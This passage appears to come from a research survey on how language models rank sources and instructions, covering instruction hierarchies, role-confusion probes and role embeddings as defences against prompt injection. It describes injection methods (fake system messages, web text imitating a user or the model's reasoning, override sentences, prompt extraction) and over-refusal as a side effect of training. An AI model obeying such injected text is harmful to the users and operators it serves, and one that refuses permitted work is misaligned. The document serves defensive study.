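Real listings differ in ways that a list of requirements doesn't capture, so Song and colleagues also swapped the website names between two items and changed nothing else. Products gained 19 to 65 percentage points when they carried a preferred site's name. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones. This fits the finding that newer models were no better at source discernment, although choosing a listing is different from revising a belief.

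A site's name can influence a model's choice most when the listing leaves out facts. When an item had no price, models sometimes justified choosing it by saying that the site was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings weakened the preference for one site over the other by between 3 and 28 points in all five models that Song and colleagues tested. The shop can therefore reduce the name's influence by retrieving pages that contain the specifications customers ask about.

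### A record of accuracy in the prompt

Designers who don't want to rely on a source's reputation can put its track record in the prompt. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a 20-week log of river forecasts by two invented villagers. One had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. Guan then asked the models to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely a statement was to be true when one or the other villager endorsed it.

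The Beta calculation gives a benchmark for new forecasts about the river. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the better forecaster's expected accuracy is 19/22, or 86 per cent, and the other's is 11/22, or 50 per cent. If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, the better forecaster's endorsement should therefore count for 36 points more than the other's. The models' differences ranged from 16 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 41 for Qwen3.5-27B, with GPT-5 at 19 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 38. All the models used the forecasters' records, though some gave them too little weight, whereas the results for real news outlets were near zero.

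The forecasting record had less influence on other subjects. Guan had the villagers endorse natural or spiritual explanations of local events, such as a summer fever blamed on either goat pens or the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the models trusted the better forecaster more on natural explanations, with differences of 18 to 30 points, but hardly more on spiritual ones, where the largest difference was 6. Llama-3.3-70B did not trust the better forecaster more on either. Spiritual explanations started close to zero, which limited the effect an endorsement could have. When Guan told the models that they lived in a village where spirits exist, the gap between natural and spiritual explanations closed in Qwen3.5-27B but remained in four others.

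The log doesn't determine how far to trust a good river forecaster about fevers, so narrow transfer isn't necessarily a mistake. But narrow transfer does mean that a record of correct range figures may not make the assistant trust the manufacturer on battery safety. The explanation for the record also matters. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, the advantage on natural explanations fell by 5 to 18 points, although the log was the same.

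A stated percentage is less dependable than a log. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test in which two models answered multiple-choice questions with four options after reading that a predictor had picked one of them. The prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as r and spread its errors evenly over the other options, so its choice should multiply the odds of that option against any other by

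r ÷ ((1 − r)/3)

This is 1 at 25 per cent accuracy, where the prediction should make no difference, and 0 at 0 per cent, where the model should rule the option out. Both models moved substantially towards the predicted option in both cases, and they moved further at 1 per cent than at 5. Mentioning an answer seems to give it weight even when the prompt describes its source as worthless. A designer who tests only high accuracies would miss this effect.

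Wording can also introduce error. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) stated that each source's past reports had been accurate 95 or 55 per cent of the time, then phrased the source's forecast in four ways. Averaging over such variants helps to separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the phrasing.

Vague warnings about a source affect a model's trust in it less than learning whether the source's reports were true. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), one model rated a reporter's reliability at 0.83 on average, and a warning that the reports were not always accurate lowered this only to 0.77. The warning mainly made the model fail more often to assess the reporter at all. When the researchers scored the model's judgements and revealed after each round whether the report had been true, its reliability rating rose from 0.51 to 0.76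 over twelve rounds. Other models in the study responded differently.

Training can make a model follow stated reliability more closely. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives its own answer a probability of p, and a source with reliability r asserts the other one. The odds in favour of the source's answer are then

((1 − p)/p) × (r/(1 − r))

which is greater than 1 only if r is greater than p. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) documents that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to switch answers roughly according to this rule after training on examples of it. The trained model followed the stated figure over the source's prestige, and did so for reliabilities that were not in its training examples.

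### Writing "trust source A over source B"

The shop's designer may prefer to write one line in the system prompt telling the assistant to trust the manufacturer over the forum. The experiments suggest that this line will usually shift the assistant toward the manufacturer, but how much depends heavily on the wording and on the model's existing preference.

Instructions to be neutral are the least effective at reducing a model's preference for particular sources. Khan and colleagues had models choose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles about the same event, and told them not to favour any source. This barely reduced the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes increased it. Song and colleagues told models that a shop's web address had no bearing on its prices, and the models' preference for certain sites changed by about one point in either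 direction. When they instead told the models that a particular retailer the models had avoided was usually cheap, the share of choices going to the preferred site fell by 7 to 23 points in all five models. Khan and colleagues' seller-picking agent, which used GPT-4.1 Nano, chose the cheapest offer 70 per cent of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48 per cent.

Liao and Cao found that a single sentence telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the outlet's advantage by 89 per cent. Like the other more successful instructions, it named something for the model to rely on, in this case evidence that was on the page. This pattern comes from different tasks and models, though, and none of these studies compared the wordings side by side.

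An instruction may weaken a model's existing preference without reversing it. Llama-4-Maverick chose the preferred site's product 96 per cent of the time before Song and colleagues praised the other retailer, and 83 per cent afterwards. The designer should therefore compare "trust the manufacturer over the forum" with "trust the forum over the manufacturer", using the same conflicting figures. If the assistant sides with the manufacturer under both instructions, it is following a preference it already had, and the instruction has no effect. Some of the tests should also repeat the forum's figure two or three times, since repetition can override a preference that holds when each source's figure appears once.

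A model that follows an instruction to favour one source makes more mistakes when that source is wrong. When Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only from what the user asserted, it relied more on the user, but the rate at which it kept a correct answer despite a false assertion fell from 45 to 33 per cent. Telling it to use only its own knowledge raised that rate to 57 per cent. Fine-tuning on a mixture of true, false and conflicting assertions had a larger effect. In the version of the model that answers without writing out its reasoning, it raised the rate from 18 to 67 per cent, but the rate at which the model accepted correct corrections fell from 92 to 65 per cent.

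## Training a model to rank instructions by who gives them

A line such as "trust the manufacturer over the forum" works only if the assistant obeys the system prompt that contains it. Developers try to make the assistant do so by training the model to rank the sources of its instructions.

### What counts as a conflict

A privilege level is the rank of the source that a message comes from. Kariyappa and Suh use four:

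system > user > history > tool

"History" means the earlier turns of the conversation. If a customer asked for prices in euros ten minutes ago and now asks for dollars, the new request takes priority.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write such a ranking as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and works down from the highest level. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that the instructions at level i allow, then

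Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

Instructions at each level narrow the set of replies that the levels above allow, and the model ignores any instruction that would rule out every remaining reply. Suppose the shop forbids discounts and a customer asks for an answer in French. The model can follow both instructions, so it should answer in French without offering a discount. If the customer asks it to promise 40 per cent off, no reply can satisfy both the shop and the customer, so the model should ignore the request. If the customer asks for French and the discount in one message, the model has to treat them as separate instructions, or it would ignore the request for French too.

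Whether a message contains an instruction depends on the rest of the conversation. Kariyappa and Suh divide each message into an instruction part and a data part, either of which can be empty. For example, an outsider's email might ask for a release date that the system prompt tells the model to keep secret. If the user asked only for a summary of new emails, the email's instruction part is empty. If the user asked the model to answer them, the same email contains an instruction to disclose the date, which the system prompt overrides. A filter that checks only the email can't distinguish these cases.

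The procedure has a gap when a low-ranked instruction doesn't contradict a higher-ranked one. A web page might tell the assistant to end every answer with an advertisement for another shop. If no one has forbidden advertisements, the instructions don't conflict and the assistant should obey. Tool output therefore keeps some authority even at the bottom of the ranking. Kariyappa and Suh close the gap by also treating any action that higher-ranked sources haven't authorised as a conflict.

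A tool can still receive authority from a higher-ranked source. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a system that requires its assistant to follow the decision of an authenticated permission checker. A document does not gain authority just because its text says it contains such a decision.

### The rankings that developers publish

Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024 with three levels: system, user and tool. According to Guo and colleagues, OpenAI has since added a fourth:

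system > developer > user > tool

Here the system message comes from OpenAI. The bicycle shop's standing instructions go in the developer message, though other companies' models would receive them in the system prompt.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates the company's hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from its defaults, which have less authority. A hard rule prohibits helping a user make a bomb, but the policy against abuse is only a default, so the model should generally comply when a user asks to be mocked. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to obey developers and users except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safe partial answer. OpenAI revises the Spec often, so anyone who tests a model against it should record which version they used. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on 18 August, and Releasebot's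 *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another on 29 October.

Anthropic ranks operators above users when their goals truly conflict, with exceptions. An operator can restrict what Claude does without giving a reason, as long as a legitimate business could plausibly have one. For example, an airline may forbid its assistant to discuss the weather, presumably to avoid seeming to predict delays. But an operator can't turn Claude against the users it is serving, and Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with. A shop can therefore forbid its assistant to discuss discounts, but the assistant should still tell a customer that it can't discuss them.

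Operators can also raise a user's rank, though never above their own, and can tell Claude to trust what users say about their occupation. That is an instruction about what to believe, and Claude follows it because of the operator's authority, whether or not the users are truthful.

A ranking is of little use if anyone can claim a higher place in it. Anthropic wants Claude to assume by default that it is not talking with Anthropic, and to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. If text in a user's turn claims to come from the operator or Anthropic, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's trust. It can be less wary when the text asks for more caution. For example, if the operator allows swearing but a note in the user's message, supposedly from the operator, forbids it, Claude can comply because it would stop swearing if the user asked. The note's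 true author matters only when the note tries to widen the set of allowed replies, since a user may only narrow it.

OpenAI ranks messages by their role, so a customer who types "this is a message from OpenAI" still has only a user's authority. Guo and colleagues tested this case with attacks that inserted a fake system message into lower-ranked text, and found that their training made the model more resistant.

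### Building conversations that test only the ranking

Wallace and colleagues used synthetic conversations with conflicting instructions to train models to follow the higher-ranked instruction. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI describe three difficulties with this kind of training.

A model can break a high-ranked instruction because it followed a lower-ranked one or because the instruction was too hard. If the system prompt asks for exactly 700 words and the model writes 640 after a user asks for something short, a reader can't tell from the reply which happened. Training on such cases may reward better counting rather than correct ranking. Guo and colleagues therefore chose simple tasks, such as including the word "kiwi", writing valid JSON (a standard data format) or keeping a PIN secret. They also had to prevent the conflicting message from making the task harder, because an attacker could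 turn an easy counting problem into one with thousands of words.

The second difficulty is grading, because if another language model grades the replies, the model in training may learn to fool it. Guo and colleagues instead wrote a short program for each task to check the replies. The program tests only whether a reply follows the high-ranked instruction, so it remains valid whatever the low-ranked message contains. They had a language model draft the tasks and programs, ran each program on sample replies that should pass or fail, and reviewed by hand the tasks whose programs graded the samples correctly. This method excludes conflicts that call for judgement, such as whether an answer about chemicals is too dangerous.

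The model may also learn to refuse every message that mentions a password, which protects the password without requiring the model to compare the ranks of any instructions. To discourage this, Guo and colleagues included tasks that only look forbidden. In one, the higher-ranked message gives the password and adds that it is not confidential, so the model loses its reward for withholding it. Other tasks combine up to six requirements, so a bare refusal may keep a PIN secret but fail to include the word "kiwi" or form valid JSON.

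During training, a second model without safety guardrails writes the conflicting message. It tests a draft on the current version of the model in training and revises it based on whether the reply passed, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then produces several replies to the final message, and the checking program determines their rewards. Guo and colleagues also included some ordinary tasks so that the model would not lose other abilities.

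### What the training changed

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, in this way. Its average success at following the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent over 16 benchmarks. When they put a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent, although the training included no such policies. They suggest that the model learned to treat an unsafe request as a conflict between the user and the policy.

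On OpenAI's internal conversations, training raised the model's success rate from 84 to 95 per cent when system and user messages conflicted, and from 83 to 95 per cent when developer and user messages conflicted. The rate stayed at 86 per cent when system and developer messages conflicted. The model's scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but its replies beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66 per cent of comparisons, down from 71. Its score on a measure of how well users like its style also fell.

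Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the tasks that punish refusal. It followed the higher-ranked instruction in 95.7 per cent of conflicts, slightly more often than the version with full training, so a designer who looked only at conflicts would have picked it. But it scored lower on tests of needless refusal, averaging 83.1 per cent compared with 95.0 (higher is better), and on helpfulness in safety-related conversations, with 61.3 per cent compared with 77.3.

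A third version, trained after the single-requirement tasks were also removed, recovered most of the lost helpfulness, at 75.1 per cent. This suggests that those tasks taught the model to refuse, since a refusal fully satisfies many of them.

None of these scores shows whether the model ranks a message by its role marker or by the style and type of the request.

### Scoring a ranking fairly

Suppose the shop tells its assistant to end every reply with the opening hours. A designer tests two models on 100 ordinary questions and on 100 where the customer also asks the assistant to leave the hours out. Model A includes the hours in 82 replies to the ordinary questions and 80 replies to the others. Model B includes them in 99 and 85.

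Model B has the better score under conflict, but conflict costs it more. Dividing each model's score under conflict by its ordinary score gives

A: 80/82 = 98 per cent
B: 85/99 = 86 per cent

Model A's ranking is nearly intact, but it is weak at following instructions in general, so training it on conflicting instructions could improve about two replies in a hundred. The same training could improve 14 in a hundred for model B. Even without this training, model B is still the better choice for the shop because it includes the hours more often in both cases.

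A test of whether a model obeys a prohibition needs another control. A model that refuses every request will never promise a discount, so it scores 100 per cent when customers ask for discounts the shop has forbidden. Testing requests for authorised discounts as well distinguishes a model that follows the shop's instructions from one that refuses everything.

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer report results for conflicts and controls separately for 32 model configurations. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 96.6 per cent when the request was compatible. When text returned by a tool conflicted with the user's task, the models resisted it 69.6 per cent of the time, and they completed 98.3 per cent of tasks when the tool output was harmless. The rates were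 about 12 points lower under conflict for system prompts and 29 points lower for tools. The system prompt comparison is cleaner because its controls keep the same kind of rule in the system prompt, whereas the tool controls measure whether the model completes a task.

McCauley and colleagues examined 10,000 of the successful replies to check that models weren't resisting tool text just by abandoning the task. They judged 79 per cent of the tasks fully completed and 17 per cent substantially completed. Fewer than 1 per cent were not attempted.

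### Where models lose the ranking

Results varied widely between models and between instructions. Grok 4.20 followed the system prompt over the user 92.7 per cent of the time, but followed the user's task over tool text only 61.2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted tool text in every case. On average, models resisted an instruction to close other customers' support tickets 94 per cent of the time, but an instruction to change the language of the reply only 46 per cent. Models may be deciding what to resist partly by how harmful a request looks. A designer who tests only for unauthorised discounts could therefore miss that any web page can make the assistant change its language or misstate a specification.

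Older open models can fail to put the system prompt above the user's instruction even in simple conflicts. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three Llama and Qwen models on pairs such as a system prompt asking for English and a user asking for French. The models followed the system prompt less than 18 per cent of the time. The researchers then measured how much each instruction contributed to the first word of the reply through each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier text. Where the user's instruction contributed more, they reduced its contribution and increased the system prompt's. With no further training, the models followed the system prompt 70 to 92 per cent of the time. Evidently the models had registered the system prompt but given the user's instruction more weight. The method requires the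 two conflicting passages to be identified first.

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they reply, so researchers can look for the step that failed. Kariyappa and Suh tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, inserting up to eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and a request that conflicted with it. They used the written reasoning to sort failures by whether the model missed an instruction, ranked the instructions wrongly, or reached the correct decision and then contradicted it in its reply.

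Failures generally increased as more exchanges were inserted, and their causes changed. When Qwen broke a formatting rule with no inserted exchanges, it had usually ranked the instructions wrongly. In longer conversations, it increasingly failed to mention the system's rule at all. On requests to reveal protected text, Qwen's failures still came mainly from wrong ranking, while in most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures, the model reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong reply. In one failure of this kind, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret code, then summarized its instructions as a computer program that included the secret code.

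The written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because it may not reflect the computation that produced the reply, and because another model classified it. But a separate test supports the idea that models can recognise a conflict and still fail to act on it. The system prompt told Gemma to respond only in English, and the user's last message asked for the previous answer in French. Gemma stayed in English 61.7 per cent of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. When the researchers asked Gemma whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it answered correctly almost every time, regardless of the number of inserted exchanges.

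Having the same model review and rewrite its draft cut failures on formatting rules by 81 to 99 per cent, depending on the model, but raised the median response time by 48 per cent. Checking for conflicts while the model writes its main reply raised it by only 17 per cent, but this can't catch a reply that departs from correct reasoning. A simpler remedy for a forgotten rule is to repeat it after the user's message. Guo and colleagues found that this made the original GPT-5-Mini follow the ranking more often. After hierarchy training, such reminders improved rule-following less and reduced general ability more.

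### Whether a stronger system prompt improves judgement

A designer may try to strengthen a ranking by rewriting the system prompt. McCauley and colleagues added instructions to ignore attempts to override a rule, and compliance on a matched set of direct conflicts rose from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent. Warnings about tool output also helped on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite resisted tool text about 31 per cent of the time. With a detailed warning, Grok's rate rose to 89 per cent and Nova's to 35.

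A rise in compliance could mean that the model distinguishes forbidden requests from permitted ones more accurately, or that it refuses more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and F the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50 per cent) is 0 and z(84 per cent) is about 1. Then

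discriminability d′ = z(H) − z(F)
criterion c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means it is more willing to refuse. A model that refuses 84 per cent of unsafe requests and 16 per cent of safe ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If a new system prompt raises these rates to 93 and 31 per cent, d′ is still 2 but c drops to −0.5, so the model refuses more unsafe requests only because it has become more willing to refuse any request.

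Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with eight different priorities, each written at three levels of detail. The most detailed prompts, which gave explicit conditions and a default action for doubtful cases, made models more inclined to refuse. The average c, which is higher when a model is more reluctant to refuse, was 0.51 with vague prompts and 0.36 with the most detailed ones. The average d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that could be due to chance. A model with these average values would refuse 75 per cent of unsafe requests and 4.6 per cent of safe ones under vague prompts, compared with 80 per cent and 5.8 per cent under the most detailed prompts. The choice of model affected d′ far more than the choice of prompt did.

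The evidence is weaker for the newest models because the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. The method also counts a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to refuse, so it can miss improvements in models that respond in these ways.

The same calculation works for a ranking if H is the rate at which a model resists conflicting instructions and F is the rate at which it needlessly refuses compatible ones. Guo and colleagues trained one version of GPT-5-Mini with tasks that penalize refusal and another without them. Their averages give a d′ of about 3.2 for the first version and 2.7 for the second. These figures are rough because the averages come from different sets of tests. They suggest that the second version, which scored higher under conflict, was worse at telling conflicting instructions from compatible ones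 and got its higher score by refusing more often.

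## Finding out whether the model reads the marker or the style of the text

A model that does well on conflicting instructions may still be ranking messages by something other than their role markers, such as their style. In training conversations, a message's style usually matches its marker. Suppose the two disagree in five of 1,000 messages. A model that relies entirely on style still identifies the source of the other 995 correctly, and the five errors add little to its training loss.

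A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. Which rule a model learns depends partly on what it already knows. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) suggest that models have weak mechanisms for reading role markers because pretraining text contains few of them. Pretraining text does contain many questions, commands and data files. Edelman and colleagues trained a toy language model in stages that imitated pretraining, chat training and training against attacks, and found that it at first identified roles mostly by content.

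### When hierarchy training hides the shortcut

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on conversations modelled on the original instruction hierarchy training. They then gave it system prompts containing instructions to refuse certain requests. They added a one-sentence instruction to ignore those restrictions, either in the user's message or in the system prompt itself. A model that relies on the markers should disregard this instruction in the user's message and give it much more weight in the system prompt.

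The fine-tuned model refused 99.8 per cent of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2 per cent when it came from the system prompt. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 100 and 74 per cent. Training had reduced the effect of the role from 26 points to less than one. The model had apparently learned to resist a certain kind of sentence wherever it appeared. If the bicycle shop's owner added a line to the system prompt suspending the rule against discounts for a week, such a model might keep refusing discounts.

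The test used only 50 prompts, and a system prompt that contradicts itself has no single correct reading. But this model would have scored nearly perfectly on an ordinary test, where the hostile sentence appears only in the user's message.

### The swap test

Wang and colleagues trained other models on harmless examples and tested them on hostile ones, to distinguish learning roles from memorising attacks. In each of about 2,300 training examples, the system prompt set a task, and the user's text could be read either as material for that task or as a separate request. In one example, the task was to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user's text was "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct reply was "Hypothetical".

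In the hostile examples, the model had to guard a password. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct resisted 10 per cent of the attempts to extract its system prompt on one benchmark and 4 per cent on a harder one. Training raised these figures to 90 and 33 per cent, so the model seemed to have become better at telling the roles apart.

The failures suggested that the model was not relying on the markers. It still obeyed a user's request to check a sentence for grammar, a task much like those that had appeared in system prompts during training. Wang and colleagues therefore swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message and changed nothing else. If the model had relied on the markers to tell the instruction from the material to work on, its replies should have changed, but they stayed largely the same. It had learned to treat certain types of task as instructions, whether they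 came from the system prompt or the user.

The researchers then added swapped examples to the training data, in which the request had moved to the user's message and the reply ignored it. With these examples included, the type of task no longer predicted the role, so a model that relied on task type made errors that training could correct. Resistance rose from 33 to 96 per cent on the harder extraction benchmark and from 33 to 72 per cent on a benchmark of attempts to gain access without the password.

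A designer can run the swap test without access to the model's parameters. The shop could put "translate the text into French" in the system prompt and "list the parts this bicycle needs" in the customer's message, then swap them. An assistant that treats the customer's text only as material to process should translate the request for parts in the first case. In the second, it should list no parts, because the sentence about French calls for none. The test suits assistants that process text for a fixed purpose. In an open conversation the customer may give instructions too, so the swap is informative only if the two requests conflict.

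### Position as a stand-in

The swapped examples removed one shortcut, but the model could still learn to rely on position, because the instruction that mattered came at the very start of the conversation in all the training data. When Wang and colleagues put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction, the model's success rate at ignoring one type of attack fell from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent. The same sentences did much less harm when they came after the main instruction.

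The content of the extra sentences might have confused the model, so the researchers also tried inserting blank tokens, and then changing only the position numbers that mark each token's place. In both tests, the model followed the main instruction less the farther it was from the start. The model gave priority to the first few tokens and treated everything after them as roughly equal. An assistant with this shortcut could fail to follow the rule against discounts if the shop's system prompt began with two paragraphs of company history. Training on examples with such preambles reduced the problem, but Wang and colleagues expect each such fix to expose a new shortcut.

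Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a related shortcut in models trained to reject injected instructions, which usually come late in a prompt (*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*). They gave Llama 3 two harmless exam questions in a row. With one such defence, the model refused the first question 6 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. Without it, the rates were 0.5 and 4 per cent. Inserting a single word common in attacks also made the defended models refuse more harmless prompts. A designer who tests only whether the assistant rejects hostile text at the end of a web page could mistake this reliance on position and wording for an ability to distinguish roles.

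### Measuring the role inside the model

These tests infer the model's rule from its replies. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, instead examined how a model represents each token while reading it. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the token from those numbers. For a hidden state h, the probability it gives to role r is

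P(r) = e^(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) ÷ Σₛ e^(wₛ·h + bₛ)

where the sum runs over all the roles, and training the probe sets the weights w and the constants b.

A probe trained on real conversations would have the same weakness as the model, since it could learn that questions come from users. Ye and colleagues avoided this by placing each passage of ordinary web text under five markers: system, user, the model's written reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the wording was the same under every marker, the probe could learn only how the marker changes the hidden states of the text that follows it.

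The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model. With the correct markers, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning. The average was 83 per cent when the researchers removed all the markers. When they put the whole conversation under the user's marker, it was 85 per cent, compared with only 2 per cent for being user text. The style of the reasoning had the same effect on the hidden states as the reasoning marker, even though the probe was not trained on any reasoning.

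The result held for other roles and models. Ye and colleagues moved users' messages from 200 conversations under the tool marker, as happens when a web page contains text written to sound like a user. In four models, the probe gave these messages a 76 to 88 per cent probability of coming from a user and a less than 20 per cent probability of coming from a tool.

The probe results may also explain the position shortcut. In gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the start of the input scored close to 100 per cent as system text, while a correctly marked system prompt placed 100 tokens later scored about 5 per cent.

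### Whether the measured confusion affects behaviour

A probe can detect a pattern that the model never uses, so Ye and colleagues compared the probe's scores with how often prompt injections succeeded in gpt-oss-20b. They made 1,000 attempts with the same request hidden in a web page, varying only how the surrounding text presented the request's source. The model carried out the request 2 per cent of the time when it had the lowest user scores and 70 per cent of the time when it had the highest.

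Some presentations might be more persuasive for reasons unrelated to the user score, so the researchers fitted a statistical model of success that accounted for the role each presentation claimed. The user score still predicted success, and they estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

A second experiment used text that imitates the model's own reasoning. Rewording the text to remove the reasoning style, while keeping the argument, lowered its average reasoning score from 79 to 29 per cent and its success rate from 61 to 10 per cent. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications succeeded 60 per cent of the time and plausible ones 63 per cent. The model accepted the text's conclusions as its own, so mistaking the source gave the text undue weight in what the model believed. When text imitates a user,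 the same mistake can give it undue weight in what the model obeys.

Gupta and Tembey (2026) found a weaker link between role confusion and successful attacks. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, they adapted the role probe to two newer models and scored how much injected text resembled system text. In Qwen3.6-35B, a successful attack scored higher than a harmless prompt in 82 per cent of random pairings, compared with 63 per cent for a failed attack. In Gemma-4-26B, the figures were 80 and 76 per cent. Measuring how far the model's attention shifted away from the trusted instruction identified successful attacks better, at 95 per cent for Qwen and 89 per cent for Gemma. Role confusion seems to be part of what makes an injection work, but many of the attacks in this test did not depend on imitating a role.

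When an attack does depend on imitation, the probe can help detect it. The software that assembles the conversation has a record of each message's true role, so it can flag any passage that the probe assigns to a different role. Edelman and colleagues trained such probes on conversations made of random tokens, and the probes separated clean conversations from imitations almost perfectly. The shop could use this method only if it can read the model's hidden states.

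### A missing boundary or a weak one

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's hidden states, but their measurements support a milder claim. When users' messages in Qwen3-30B had the correct marker, their average scores were 83.6 per cent for user and 4.1 per cent for tool, or odds of about 20 to 1. Under the tool marker, the scores were 75.7 and 19.5 per cent, or about 4 to 1, so changing the marker cut the odds by a factor of about five.

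If style and marker each multiply the odds by a fixed amount, their effects can be separated. The style alone would give odds of √(20 × 4), or about 9 to 1, in favour of the user. The marker would multiply or divide those odds by √(20 ÷ 4), or about 2.2. By these rough figures, which come from averages, the marker shifts the odds in the right direction, but too little to outweigh the style. An appendix to the same paper calls the markers "weak offsets" to the style, which fits these figures better than the paper's conclusion does.

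Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it could identify the marker around neutral web text with high accuracy, so the hidden states do contain information about the marker when the style of the text offers no competing cue. The probe reads only some directions in the hidden states, and the model may hold information about the marker in others.

Behaviour is further evidence that models distinguish the system prompt from user text. Before its hierarchy fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 refused 26 percentage points more often when the overriding sentence came from the user than when it came from the system prompt. The sentence was the same in both cases, but moving it changed both its marker and its position, so either could explain the difference.

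Imitation role markers, as well as style, can mislead models. Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent a given passage. In some conversations the wording was misleading, and in others the wording was random but the text around it imitated role markers. Every model often answered wrongly in both cases, but some relied more on wording and others more on the imitation markers.

When hostile text combined the two cues, models differed in how much they still distinguished it from a real user. Edelman and colleagues measured how often a model carried out certain tasks when the text imitated a user, as a percentage of how often it did so when a real user asked. The figure was 63 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, so it still treated the imitation differently from a real user. GPT-5.4 treated them almost the same, at 96 per cent.

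Training can strengthen a weak boundary, as the swapped examples did. But strengthening it against one false cue may not help with another. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading wording, but it remained vulnerable to misleading structure. In their toy model, the same kind of training increased that vulnerability. The training data therefore has to include conflicts between the real marker and each false cue.

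### A separate embedding for each role

Another approach is to strengthen the true signal of a text's source. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which is the same whether the token came from the shop or from a stranger's web page.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, tested role embeddings, which add a second list of numbers to every token to show its role:

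input = token embedding + role embedding

During fine-tuning, the model learned one embedding for each of four roles: system, user, data and the model's output. With no hostile examples in the training data, Llama-2-13B resisted 66 per cent of injected instructions on average with these embeddings, compared with 51 per cent when only special marker tokens separated the roles. With hostile examples in training, the embeddings raised resistance to attacks unlike those examples from 83 to 90 per cent. Wu and colleagues tested only single exchanges and models of up to 13 billion parameters, and they report limited protection against attackers who adapt to the defence.

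The added signal may also fade as the text passes through the network. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to distinguish instructions from data at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With role embeddings, the classifiers were perfect at the input, but in later layers they were only about as accurate as classifiers trained on a model without role embeddings. Role embeddings also did not consistently improve how well the six models in the study separated instructions from data.

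Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, counter the fading by adding a role signal at every layer. Each layer has its own set of role vectors, which together add 0.005 per cent to the size of an eight-billion-parameter model. Simple handwritten attacks almost never succeeded, whether the model had marker tokens, role embeddings or signals at every layer, so those results can't be used to rank the designs. The designs differed more under attacks that software had optimised against the model's own parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, these attacks succeeded 38 per cent of the time with marker tokens, 48 per cent with role embeddings and 4 per cent with signals at every layer. The advantage was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B under a different training method, where the rate fell only from 4 per cent with role embeddings to 2.8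 per cent with signals at every layer. The method has no formal guarantee, and it too was tested only on single exchanges.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes another response to fading, in which the model multiplies the role embedding by a learned number that can grow if later processing dilutes the signal. Such additions disturb representations that the rest of the network depends on, so the model has to relearn ordinary tasks.

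### Rotating the data

Zverev and colleagues change the embeddings of data without adding anything to them. Their method, ASIDE, splits the numbers in each data token's embedding into pairs and rotates every pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

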